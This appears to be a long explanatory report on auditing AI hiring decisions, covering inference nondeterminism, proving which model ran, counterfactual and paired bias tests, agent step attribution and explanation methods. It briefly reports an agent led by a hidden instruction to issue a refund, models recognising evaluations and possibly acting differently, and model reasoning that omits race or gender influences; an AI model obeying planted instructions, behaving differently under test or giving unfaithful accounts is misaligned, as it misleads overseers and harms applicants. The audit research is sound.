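Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how much a model's output varies when the same prompt is repeated. The researchers sent "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

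Different wording between runs need not mean a different decision, but small differences can also change results. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier tests of hosted models in which repeated runs, with settings that should have removed all randomness, produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst scores on a task. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that models that write out long reasoning before they answer are especially vulnerable, because a rounding difference near the start can change the rest of the reasoning.

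### Making runs repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab fixed this by rewriting the GPU programs so that they always add numbers in the same order, whatever the batch size. All 1,000 Feynman texts were then identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the change increased the time to answer 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42 seconds.

Engineers have since reduced the slowdown and extended the method to random sampling. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a widely used program for serving models. SGLang also let users attach a seed to each request, a number from which the software generates all its random choices. A hospital that stored the seed could repeat a decision exactly without setting the temperature to 0.

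These modes slow down every request in a batch, including those that nobody will need to repeat. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by generating text at full speed and then recomputing short stretches of it in a fixed order, but only for the requests that need to be repeatable. If a recomputed token differs, the software goes back and continues from that point. With one such request among eleven, the system produced 911 tokens per second, against 931 with no repeatability and 415 in SGLang's repeatable mode. A supplier could offer this for hiring decisions without applying it to its other customers' requests.

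Zhao and colleagues found that fixed-order programs can cut the throughput of very large models by up to 74%. Their system instead keeps the fast programs and makes every batch the same size by filling empty places with dummy requests. Its throughput was 15% to 324% higher than that of the fixed-order programs, but it suits busy servers, because on a quiet one most of the computation goes to dummy requests. According to *Vosti* (2026), repeatable modes are now available in production serving software.

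These methods do not help if the hardware has changed. Zhao and colleagues promise identical output only when the chips, the software versions and the division of work between chips are the same, so Mahale treats a replay as valid only within one fixed set of hardware and software. Where the operator cannot keep that set unchanged, he proposes that investigators re-run the unchanged case many times to measure how much the result varies on its own, and report no effect smaller than that variation.

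### Re-running the nurse's case 200 times

Suppose the hospital kept a full record except for the random numbers. The investigator re-runs the decision 200 times with fresh random numbers and changes nothing else. If the agent rejects the nurse 186 times and accepts her 14 times, the rejection rate is 93%. The margin of error is about 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 / 200) = 0.035, so the true rate is probably between 89% and 97%.

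The rejection was therefore typical of how this system treats this application, so the hospital cannot dismiss it as a fluke. Other nurses with similar files have probably been treated the same way. The 14 acceptances also mean that an applicant with an identical file could have been accepted by luck, and the nurse might reasonably object to that.

If the agent had rejected her in only 14 of the 200 runs, the result would have been harder to interpret. The original rejection might have been due to chance, or the investigator might have failed to restore something, such as an instruction the hospital has since deleted.

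The investigator cannot tell from the count what the agent believed on the original run. Suppose the stored page shows a valid licence, which rules out a missing or outdated record. An agent that usually misreads this page would reject her about 93% of the time, and so might an agent that reads it correctly but objects to a gap in her employment. The 186 rejections could also be a mixture of the two. Even if the agent cited an expired licence in all 186, the investigator would know only what it usually writes. The original run was one random sample of the agent's behaviour, and nobody can repeat it without the random numbers it used.

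### Was it the same model?

A re-run also depends on the hospital or its supplier telling the truth about which model it used. Either could give the investigator a newer model that reads licences correctly and claim it was in use all along. Systems running under the same model name can also behave differently. Karvonen and colleagues report that when the AI company Moonshot tested its Kimi K2 model as served by other firms, some matched its own version only 61% to 72% of the time on a rough measure of how the model used tools. An outsider who doubts the claim about which model was used could check it with any of four kinds of evidence.

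#### Commitments published in advance

A commitment fixes a file without revealing it. It uses a hash function *H*, the fingerprinting tool that also protects logs, in three steps:

1. Before the hospital uses its agent, it computes *c* = *H*(*m*, *r*), where *m* contains the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the hospital's instructions, and *r* is a secret random number.
2. It publishes *c* or deposits it with a regulator.
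3. After a complaint, it shows *m* and *r* to the investigator, who recomputes the fingerprint and checks that it equals *c*.

The random number stops outsiders from guessing a short rule, such as a cut-off score, and testing the guess against the fingerprint. The hospital cannot later substitute a different file, because it would have to find one with the same fingerprint.

*Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) extends the idea to individual decisions. For each decision, the paper's software signs a packet containing the inputs, the prediction and the versions of the model and policy. It then combines the packets' fingerprints into a tree with a single fingerprint at the top. In tests on invented credit applicants, the software produced about 4,120 packets a second, far more than a hospital would need.

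The weakness of model commitments is that they assume an honest issuer. A hospital could commit to one model, run another and write the first one's name in every packet. The commitment proves that the file being examined existed at the time, but not that it made the decision. If the hospital rents its model, the supplier would have to make the commitment, since the hospital never sees the weights.

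#### Secure hardware

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they are running, which engineers call attestation. It works roughly as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the server starts, the chip takes a fingerprint of the software it loads and shields that software's memory from the rest of the machine.
3. A client sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprint.
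4. The client checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key and compares the fingerprint with the one the supplier published.

The random number prevents the supplier from replaying an old statement. To link the statement to the nurse's rejection, the software inside the shielded area would also have had to check the fingerprint of the weights and sign its output at the time of the decision. A statement obtained after she complains describes the server at that later time.

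Attestation takes much less computation than a mathematical proof, because the chip runs the model normally and adds only encryption and signatures. However, as Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, the client has to trust the hardware. This means trusting that the manufacturer has protected its keys and that nobody with physical access to the server has extracted one. Someone must also have inspected the software, because the chip will attest to a program even if it is faulty.

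#### Zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic proof lets a client check a computation without repeating it or having the weights. If it is also zero-knowledge, it reveals nothing about the weights. The supplier and client proceed as follows:

1. The supplier converts the model to whole-number arithmetic, which removes the rounding problem, and publishes a commitment to the weights.
2. It runs the model and commits to the intermediate values.
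3. It expresses the computation as equations between polynomials, which hold only if every step was correct, and evaluates them at random points. The points are derived from the commitments, so the supplier cannot choose convenient ones.
4. The client checks these evaluations against the commitments, the prompt and the reply.

A few random points are enough because two different polynomials of degree *d* can agree at no more than *d* points. If the supplier must answer at a point drawn at random from *q* possibilities, a false equation passes with probability at most *d*/*q*. Sable, Solberg's proof system, draws most of these points from about 2¹²⁴ possibilities. Even for a polynomial of degree one million, the chance of passing would be at most about 1 in 2¹⁰⁴.

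These proofs became much faster in 2026. *Beyond Training* (2026), a September review, still judged them far too costly for commercial use with the largest models. On 2 November, Anthropic released a research prototype called FlashProve. It proves about 110 tokens a second on one GPU, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens with the same model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Sable, which appeared the same month, has different trade-offs.

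| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model tested | Llama 4 Maverick, about 400 billion parameters (about 17 billion active per token) | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed on one GPU | About 110 tokens a second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds |
| Proving time compared with running the model | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Size of proof | 18.8 MB | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
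| Time to check on one processor core | About 21 seconds | About 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Covers random sampling | No | Yes |

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, which is trivial for a hiring decision even though the overheads look prohibitive. Whole-number arithmetic is exactly repeatable, so the supplier could keep the inputs and seed for each decision and produce a proof only when an applicant complains.

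The limits on what the proofs cover are more serious for the nurse. Her application, the licence page and the hospital's instructions could easily exceed the limit of 1,024 tokens, about 750 words. FlashProve also cannot prove a reply that involved random choices. Sable can, but it would gradually leak a secret model's weights over about 20,000 proofs, so for now it suits models whose weights are already public.

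A supplier also cannot run its ordinary model and prove the output afterwards, because the whole-number version sometimes chooses different tokens. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that none of 192 replies generated in the ordinary way matched the whole-number model's first choice at every token. Sable's whole-number version of Qwen2.5-32B chose the same token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The hospital would therefore have to use the whole-number model from the start and accept any loss of quality. On two newer models, Solberg measured losses of less than two percentage points on standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic.

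The client no longer has to trust the supplier or a chipmaker, but does have to trust the checking program. FlashProve's designers proved the mathematics of their protocol in Lean, a language whose proofs are checked by computer. The fast checker people would normally use has no such guarantee, although it agreed with the slower Lean version on every test proof. The client also needs to know which model the commitment refers to. With Sable, anyone can compute the commitment from public weights. With a secret model, a proof shows only that the supplier used the model it had committed to. That is much more informative if an auditor has tested that model.

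#### Statistical checks of the output

Karvonen and colleagues developed a cheaper test that looks for traces of the wrong model in the text itself. It relies on a common way of sampling, in which the software adds random noise to each possible token's score and picks the highest total. The test has four steps:

1. The supplier and the checker agree on a seed, so both can generate the same noise.
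2. The supplier produces its text as usual.
3. The checker feeds the finished text through a trusted copy of the model, adds the noise and sees which token this copy would have chosen at each position.
4. The checker measures the gap between that token's total and the total of the token the supplier claims, and averages the gaps over many tokens.

For example, suppose the trusted copy scores "reject" 5.0 and "advance" 4.6, and the noise adds 0.1 and 0.9 respectively. The totals are 5.1 and 5.5, so an honest supplier should have produced "advance". If the record shows "reject", the gap is 0.4. One gap proves little, because harmless rounding differences also cause gaps. The checker therefore compares the average gap with the averages from runs known to be honest. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly.

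The test is good at detecting when a model's weights have been stored with only four bits each, a common way to save money. With 300 tokens of output, it separated these compressed models from runs of the claimed model almost perfectly. Small changes were harder to detect when runs of the claimed model came from different types of GPU, because those runs already differed from one another. The supplier does no extra computing, and the checker can process the whole text in one pass, which is faster than generating it.

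A one-line rejection of the nurse is far too short to identify the model that produced it, so an investigator would have to pool the decisions on many applicants. That would show whether the hospital generally used the model it named, but not whether it used that model for her. The investigator also needs a trusted copy of the model's weights, which is easy to get if the model is public but requires the supplier's cooperation if it is secret.

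A variant needs only two tokens, because the supplier also sends a compressed version of the model's activations. But it gives weaker evidence, since the activations show only that the model processed the text, not that it wrote it. A dishonest supplier could write any text, run the right model over it and send matching activations.

### What a proved computation leaves open

If the nurse's hospital had used a system like Sable, a valid proof from the supplier would show the investigator exactly what text the model received, including the licence page. It would also show that the committed model had produced the rejection from that text. The proof would not cover the look-up, so the register's log would still be the best evidence that the page was genuine.

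If the page showed a valid licence, the proof would hold whether the model had misread the date or read it correctly and rejected her for another reason, because the computation would have run correctly in both cases. An investigator could not learn from the proof which, if any, of the certified values represented "expired", because it establishes only that the supplier calculated them correctly. Commitments, attestation and statistical checks can also identify the computation but not interpret it.

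## Testing a decision by changing its inputs

Running the nurse's application again without changes shows how often the agent rejects her, but not why. To find out whether the licence page affected the decision, an investigator can replace the page, run the agent again and compare the results. This counterfactual test gives evidence of what the system used.

### One change to one decision

The test has five steps:

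1. Pick the fact in question, and write down in advance what result would count against the suspicion.
2. Re-run the recorded case many times without changes, because identical runs can differ.
3. Change that fact, and nothing else, wherever it appears in the input.
4. Re-run the changed case equally often with the same versions and settings.
5. Compare how often each version of the case leads to the decision.

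The third step needs care. If the nurse had also typed an expiry date on her application form, replacing only the register page could give the agent two conflicting dates. The investigator would then be measuring how the agent handles a contradiction.

In the hospital's full record, the agent received a copy of the register saved on 25 March, three days before the nurse renewed her licence. The investigator replaces the copy with the page that the live register showed on 14 April, the day she applied. In this illustrative case, the agent rejects her in 186 of 200 runs with the old page and in 38 of 200 with the current one. The rejection rates and the difference between them are:

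186/200 = 0.93 and 38/200 = 0.19, so the difference is 0.74.

The standard error of that difference is

√(0.93 × 0.07/200 + 0.19 × 0.81/200) = 0.033,

and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% interval of 0.74 ± 0.065. The current page therefore lowers the rejection rate by 74 percentage points, with an interval of 67.5 to 80.5.

This is strong evidence that the agent's decision depended on the page, and that it did not reject her for something unrelated to her licence. The remaining 38 rejections need another explanation. The agent might sometimes misread even a current page, or it might object to a gap in her employment. The investigator could keep the current page, fill the gap and run the test again.

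The two rates describe the agent's general behaviour, but the nurse wants to know about one run. If the hospital had stored the random numbers from that run, the investigator could reuse them with the current page. Without them, the investigator can only estimate a range from the two rates. Out of 100 sets of random numbers, the agent would reject her on 93 with the old page and on 19 with the current page. If all 19 are among the 93, the current page would prevent 74 of the 93 rejections, or 80%. At least 12 of the 19 must be among the 93, because only seven sets lie outside the 93, so the current page could prevent at most 81 of the 93 rejections, or 87%. Ignoring sampling error, the chance that the current page would have prevented the original rejection is therefore between 80% and 87%.

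### Choosing which change to report

An organisation can also give people the result of such a test as an explanation. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this for all kinds of automated decisions. In its example, a lender tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her income was £30,000 and would have offered her one at £45,000. She can check the income figure, dispute it or try to earn more, without learning how the model works. The Court of Justice made much the same suggestion in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that an agency could tell people how far different data would have changed their result.

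The investigator in the nurse's case started with a suspected fact. Software that writes counterfactual explanations starts with the outcome and searches for the smallest change that would reverse it. If *x* is the real case, the software looks for a changed case *x*′ that minimises

λ(*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′).

Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's score for the changed case, *y*′ is the score the person needed, and *d* measures how far the changed case is from the real one. The software raises λ until *f*(*x*′) is close enough to *y*′.

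The answer depends heavily on *d*, because someone has to decide how many pounds of income count as much as a year of employment. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between people, and adding up the results. To test this, they trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year marks from their earlier grades, their entrance exam score and their race, and searched for changes that would bring each prediction to the average. One student with an above-average prediction had a grade average of 3.7 and an exam score of 48. With a distance that ignored the features' different scales, the search returned a grade average of −1.6, which is impossible. With the suggested distance, it kept the grade average the same and lowered the exam score to 32.4.

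In the same experiment, one model made the predictions for all five students in the example. For the two Black students, the explanation changed their race to white as well as raising their exam scores, so the predictions depended on race. For the three white students, it changed only the exam score. A student whose explanation leaves out race therefore cannot conclude that race played no part.

Different search programs also give different answers. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) compares ten of them on a single credit applicant and shows that their explanations vary widely. According to *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026), methods disagree most when they pursue different goals, such as changing few features or staying close to realistic cases. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) points out that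 nearly all methods report only changes that are sufficient to alter the decision, not changes that are necessary to alter it, so a person who learns one way to a better result still does not know whether there were others.

An operator can choose which explanation to give. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) warn in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* that a decision-maker who discloses only some factors can do so in its own interest. For example, the hospital could tell the nurse that its agent would probably have accepted her if she had applied in March. That would be true, since the saved page showed a valid licence until the end of that month, but it would suggest that her timing was the problem and hide the fact that the page was outdated. Offering several explanations, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, would help, but it would be better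 to let her choose which fact the hospital must change when it tests the decision.

### Paired tests across many cases

The nurse's test cannot show whether the agent treats groups of people differently. Researchers test for that by making the same change in many cases. Economists first did this with human recruiters, sending employers fictitious applications that differed only in the applicant's name.

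Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, used the method on 14 language models. They wrote four pairs of applicant profiles for each of 6,006 real US job postings, 24,024 pairs in all. The two profiles in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model read one profile at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview.

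Pairs that get the same answer twice say nothing about the gap, so the usual test, McNemar's, counts only the others. If *b* pairs favour the White name and *c* the Black name, the statistic is

(|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*).

If names made no difference, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo, a 2023 model from OpenAI, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the statistic is 509²/1,396, or about 186. The gap of 510 pairs out of 24,024 is 2.1 percentage points in favour of White names. An earlier field experiment found a 1.6-point gap among human recruiters at 108 large US companies. The 13 models released in 2024 or later showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black names. The largest was 3.0 points, for Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B.

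An average gap can hide a lot of individual harm. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total. Judging by its average gap, roughly 2,180 of these favoured the Black name and 1,460 the White name. A regulator looking only at the average would see a slight preference for Black applicants and miss the Black-named profiles that did worse than an identical profile with a White name. Some of these differences may come from associations with particular names, or from variation between runs.

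Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found smaller effects in five mostly newer models. They fixed their main test in advance and sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage. Each model scored the same profiles from 1 to 5, gave each a yes or no, and ranked them in groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups showed a reliable difference after correction for the number of tests. Being first in the list improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places, which was about as large as, or larger than, any difference between groups.

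Finding no difference means little if the test could not have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran planted differences of known size in the triage rankings. The test estimated a planted difference of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the margin of error for the smaller estimate included zero. The test would therefore have caught a large bias but could have missed a small one. In a side experiment, reworded instructions seemed to produce a racial gap of 0.32, but Vohra and Ravikiran found that the two groups had received different applications. The gap fell to 0.01 after they corrected for this.

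Tests with minimal instructions may also miss biases that appear in practice. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, told several models not to discriminate and found almost no bias in a simple hiring test. When they added ordinary details, such as a company's name, location and description of its culture, gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points appeared, in favour of Black and female candidates. Mistral Small's gap rose from 2% to 11%. An investigator who wants to know how the hospital's agent treats applicants therefore has to test it with the hospital's own instructions.

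Paired tests can also reveal an influence that a model's stated reasons omit. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the researchers changed only the signal of race or gender. The model's written reasoning did not mention race or gender in any of these cases.

### Agents that take several steps

Many systems make a decision in several steps, and a change in one step can affect later ones. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, varied applicants' names and had four models write nearly a million résumé summaries for a later model to judge. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the evaluative wording shifted, mostly in extreme cases. In a simulated hiring decision, these shifts made results less stable in both directions, so a test that looks for consistent harm to one group might miss them.

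With an agent, an investigator may also need to know which step was decisive. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) describes a customer-service agent that reads a message with a hidden instruction to issue a refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step that issued the refund only carried out the earlier decision. To find the decisive step, Shah's software reruns the agent many times from each step through to the end and measures how often the bad outcome recurs.

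The result depends on what happens to the steps after the one that changes. Mahale distinguishes three measures, each of which is the average outcome after the change minus the original outcome:

- The *total effect with fresh randomness* lets every later step run again with new random numbers.
- The *total effect with the original randomness* lets every later step run again with the random numbers it drew the first time.
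- The *direct effect* forces every later step to repeat what it originally did.

Mahale compares them on the four-step chain that also shows why random numbers belong in a decision record. Each step produces 0 or 1. The first and third steps are coin flips that affect nothing. The second step is a retrieval, which produces either value with equal probability. The fourth is an action, which copies the retrieval's value with probability 0.9 and otherwise produces the opposite value. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and action values. In the original run, both were 1, so the outcome was 1.

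| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, original randomness | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier irrelevant step | −0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieval | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| Later irrelevant step | −0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 |

When steps are rerun with fresh randomness, the earlier irrelevant step looks exactly as important as the retrieval. Redoing the earlier step also reruns the retrieval, which then produces 1 only half the time. The action follows the retrieval, so the average outcome falls from 1 to 0.5. Redoing the retrieval itself lowers the average by the same amount. Mahale proves that the two scores are equal on every run of this chain, so more runs would not separate them.

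Reusing the original random numbers solves this problem. If only the irrelevant coin flip changes, the retrieval draws the same number and produces 1 again, so the outcome does not change. If the retrieval changes from 1 to 0, the action copies it, as it did in the original run, and the outcome falls to 0. The average outcome over both possible retrievals is 0.5, which gives an effect of −0.50. The direct effect is half as large, because the action stays at 1 and only the retrieval's own contribution changes. The other half of the effect passes through the action.

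Even so, a score of zero with the original randomness does not prove that a step was irrelevant. In about one run in ten, the action does the opposite of the retrieval. In such a run, if the retrieval is 1, the action is 0 and the outcome is 0.5. Changing the retrieval to 0 with the same random numbers makes the action 1, and the outcome is still 0.5. The retrieval's effect through the action exactly cancels its direct effect, which is 0.25 in size, so its total effect is zero. The effects cancel exactly because the retrieval and the action have equal weight. Mahale found no exact cancellation when he gave them unequal weights, but an investigator with one real decision does not know the weights.

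A zero can also mean that the test changed nothing. If a step always produces the same result from the same input, redoing it will show zero effect, however decisive the step was. Mahale therefore reports how often redoing a step changed its result. The nurse's test avoids this problem because the investigator makes the look-up return a specific new page instead of just repeating it.

Shah deals with the misleading early steps differently, by taking the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero as the point where the outcome became settled. On Mahale's chain, this rule chose the action in all 60 test runs, while the largest total effect with the original randomness pointed to the retrieval in 52 of them. Both answers are defensible, since the action is where a last check could have stopped the error and the retrieval is where the error came from.

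Neither approach handles errors that cause harm only in combination. Suppose the nurse would have been accepted if either the register copy had been current or the recruiter had opened the live register. Correcting either fault alone prevents the rejection, so each looks fully responsible. Shah's software also tests combinations of steps and divides the responsibility among them. In a simulated failure that required two errors, it assigned them 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct equal split. Attribution scores for a single model's inputs use a similar idea.

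Reusing random numbers is also harder with real language models than on this chain. Once a changed page alters the probabilities of the next words, the same random number can select a different word even when the old one is still likely. In Mahale's simulation, which used a vocabulary of 32 words and a modest change in probabilities, one common way of reusing the numbers selected the same word 41% of the time, compared with 82% for the best possible method. That method needs the original word probabilities, which the operator would have to store.

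### How tests can mislead

Changing one thing can create a case that would rarely or never occur. Holding the action in Mahale's chain at 1 while changing the retrieval to 0 produces a combination that the agent would choose only one time in ten. In the nurse's case, an investigator might replace the register page but leave a note in which the agent had already written "licence expired". The investigator would learn little about how the agent normally decides from its reaction to this contradiction.

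*Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) describes a similar problem in agents that change their surroundings. Researchers can save such an agent partway through a task, edit its record of events and let it continue. But if the agent has already deleted a file, removing the deletion from its record does not bring the file back. To measure the full effect of the deletion, researchers have to restart the agent from a point before it.

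Saved copies can also fail to behave like the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored 24 saved states of a simulated task in which tools sometimes failed at random, using a fixed script to make the choices in place of a language model. The restored copies had matching fingerprints, but they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when they failed 20% of the time. The saved files did not include the current position in the sequence of random numbers, and restoring it removed every difference. Comparing the copies only with one another would not have revealed the problem, because they always agreed, so an investigator should also compare an unchanged re-run with the recorded decision. The divergences never changed the final result of the task in this experiment, though with a real language model they might.

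Changing one input at a time can also mislead when inputs move together. In an example from Barocas and colleagues, a lender considers income and length of employment. A rejected applicant receives the explanation that a higher income would have got him the loan. He might move to a better-paid job, but that resets his length of employment, and he could be refused again. If he waits for a raise, both figures go up, and he may need less extra income than the explanation suggested. The explanation is accurate about the model but is poor advice for the applicant. Barocas and colleagues argue that a useful explanation has to account for how people can actually change these figures.

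Researchers testing for discrimination cannot change an applicant's race, so they change something that signals it. A name can suggest social class as well as race. Karvonen and Marks used membership of college alumni groups, comparing the historically Black universities Howard and Morehouse with Georgetown and Emory, and accept that a college also signals prestige and region. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that different signals of the same group are not interchangeable. According to the summary in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the study covered 14.8 million prompts, and both the size and the direction of the apparent bias varied with the signal. A company could therefore get a clean result by choosing the signal to which its system reacts least. Investigators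 can guard against this by using several signals and reporting all the results.

A system might also behave differently when it detects a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and newer models from each closed-source company did better than older ones. The scores don't show whether models act differently when they detect a test.

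Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models said that they were being tested and behaved much as before, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model because it appeared to recognise the evaluation. In Vohra and Ravikiran's study, models ranked four candidates who were identical except for their names. They ranked the candidates equally every time and, when asked about the request afterwards, described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. But they also ranked candidates equally every time when only a hobby differed, so they may simply have given identical applications identical ranks. When the researchers hid the comparison among applications of varying quality, the models described the request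 as such a test only 2% of the time.

The nurse's test should be hard to detect for the same reason. The agent receives one real application, its usual instructions and a register page in the usual format, and never sees the two versions side by side. A page labelled "test record", or a look-up that returns an answer in an unfamiliar format, would reveal the test.

### The same behaviour from different pictures

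Even a well-run test does not establish what the system took the facts to be. Wachter and colleagues say their explanations show how a decision depends on external facts, and they consider this an advantage because people can use the explanations without understanding a model's internal state. For an investigator who wants to know about that internal state, this focus on external facts is the method's main limit.

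Suppose two agents read the nurse's outdated page, which shows an expiry date that has passed. A mistaken agent believes her licence has expired. A cautious agent recognizes that she may have renewed it since then, but follows an instruction to reject anyone whose licence it cannot confirm. Both reject applicants when the date on the page has passed and accept them when it has not, so both could produce the illustrative 186 and 38 rejections. Further changes to the date would not tell them apart.

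The difference matters to the hospital because, if it told its agent to check the live register whenever it was unsure, the cautious agent would find the renewal and accept the nurse, but the mistaken agent would reject her again because it was never unsure. An investigator could also test the agent with that instruction, but only after guessing that it might be cautious, and an agent with a third understanding of the case might respond in the same way.

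## Explanations from software and from the system itself

Changing the register page could not show whether the agent believed the nurse's licence had expired or merely could not confirm it, so an investigator might look for an explanation of the decision. Software can calculate which inputs contributed most to a model's output, and a language model can write its own account of why it rejected the nurse. An explanation is faithful if it names what produced the decision, but an unfaithful one can sound just as plausible.

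### Reason codes

US lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons, usually in short phrases such as "length of employment", which lenders call reason codes. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender cannot simply cite its internal standards or a failed score, according to *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, a guide from the trade association America's Credit Unions.

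ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026) describes a bank that refused a mortgage to a non-permanent resident with a strong credit score and enough income, because it could not tell whether the income would continue. The bank asked whether to cite "insufficient income" or "immigration status". The journal advised against both, because neither was the actual reason. An applicant who read "insufficient income" might have looked for a better-paid job, which would not have helped.

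The rules still require less than an investigator would want. A lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. It also does not have to disclose the figure it held, so an applicant who has lived at the same address for nine years would not learn from this code that the lender's file listed nine months.

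For a scoring formula, the commentary accepts two methods of choosing the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just passed, or furthest below the average for all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of employment | 10 | 18 | 20 |
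| Existing debt | 20 | 22 | 33 |
| Payment history | 25 | 22 | 27 |
| Total | 55 | 62 | 80 |

Her biggest shortfall is in employment when she is compared with those who just passed (8 points, versus 2 for debt), but in debt when she is compared with all applicants (13 points, versus 10 for employment). A lender that gave only the top reason could truthfully give either one. In practice it would probably list both, since the commentary suggests that up to four reasons can be useful. Anyone who has the points can easily check these reasons by recomputing the table.

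Some lenders combine a formula with human judgement. The reasons for a rejection must then come from the stage that the applicant failed. If she passed the formula and a loan officer turned her down, the lender has to report what the officer considered. A similar rule for hiring could be useful because it would require the nurse's employer to establish whether the agent or the recruiter had rejected her.

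In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew a circular on credit refusals based on complex algorithms and another on the proper use of sample forms, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. The commentary still requires lenders to give the actual reasons for a refusal, so a lender that replaces its formula with a neural network has to find those reasons some other way.

### Attribution scores

A neural network does not award separate points for income and debt, but lenders can use software to score how much each input contributed to a particular output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP.

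LIME makes many altered copies of the applicant's file, runs the model on each, and fits a linear formula to the results near her case. The formula's coefficients are the scores.

SHAP borrows from game theory. The Shapley value is a way to divide a joint payoff among the players who earned it, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains, and SHAP treats each input, or feature, as a player. Let *v*(*S*) be the model's average output when the features in the set *S* have the applicant's values and the rest come from a baseline, usually a sample of other people. With *d* features, the score of feature *i* is

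φᵢ = Σ [(|*S*| − 1)! (*d* − |*S*|)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S*) − *v*(*S* without *i*)],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that contains *i*. The fraction weights the sets so that the result is the average effect of adding feature *i*, over every order in which one could add the features.

Suppose a model uses only income and debt, and produces these invented probabilities of approval.

| Features set to the applicant's values | Average probability of approval |
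|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Income only | 40% |
| Debt only | 50% |
| Both | 10% |

The probability falls by 20 points if the software adds her income first, and by 40 if it adds her income after her debt. Her income therefore scores −30, the average of the two changes, and by the same reasoning her debt scores −20. Together they make −50, the gap between her 10% and the average of 60%. Shapley values are the only scores that have both this property, which *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) calls local accuracy, and a few other reasonable properties.

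An exact calculation requires 2ᵈ values of *v*, which is four for two features and more than a million for 20. With more features than that, the software generally has to approximate.

### What a score does not show

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) showed that it isn't safe to conclude from a score of −30 for income that a higher income would help, or from a score of zero that a feature doesn't matter. People who see the scores will probably draw both conclusions. The paper cites a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded that entry criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the trial's results.

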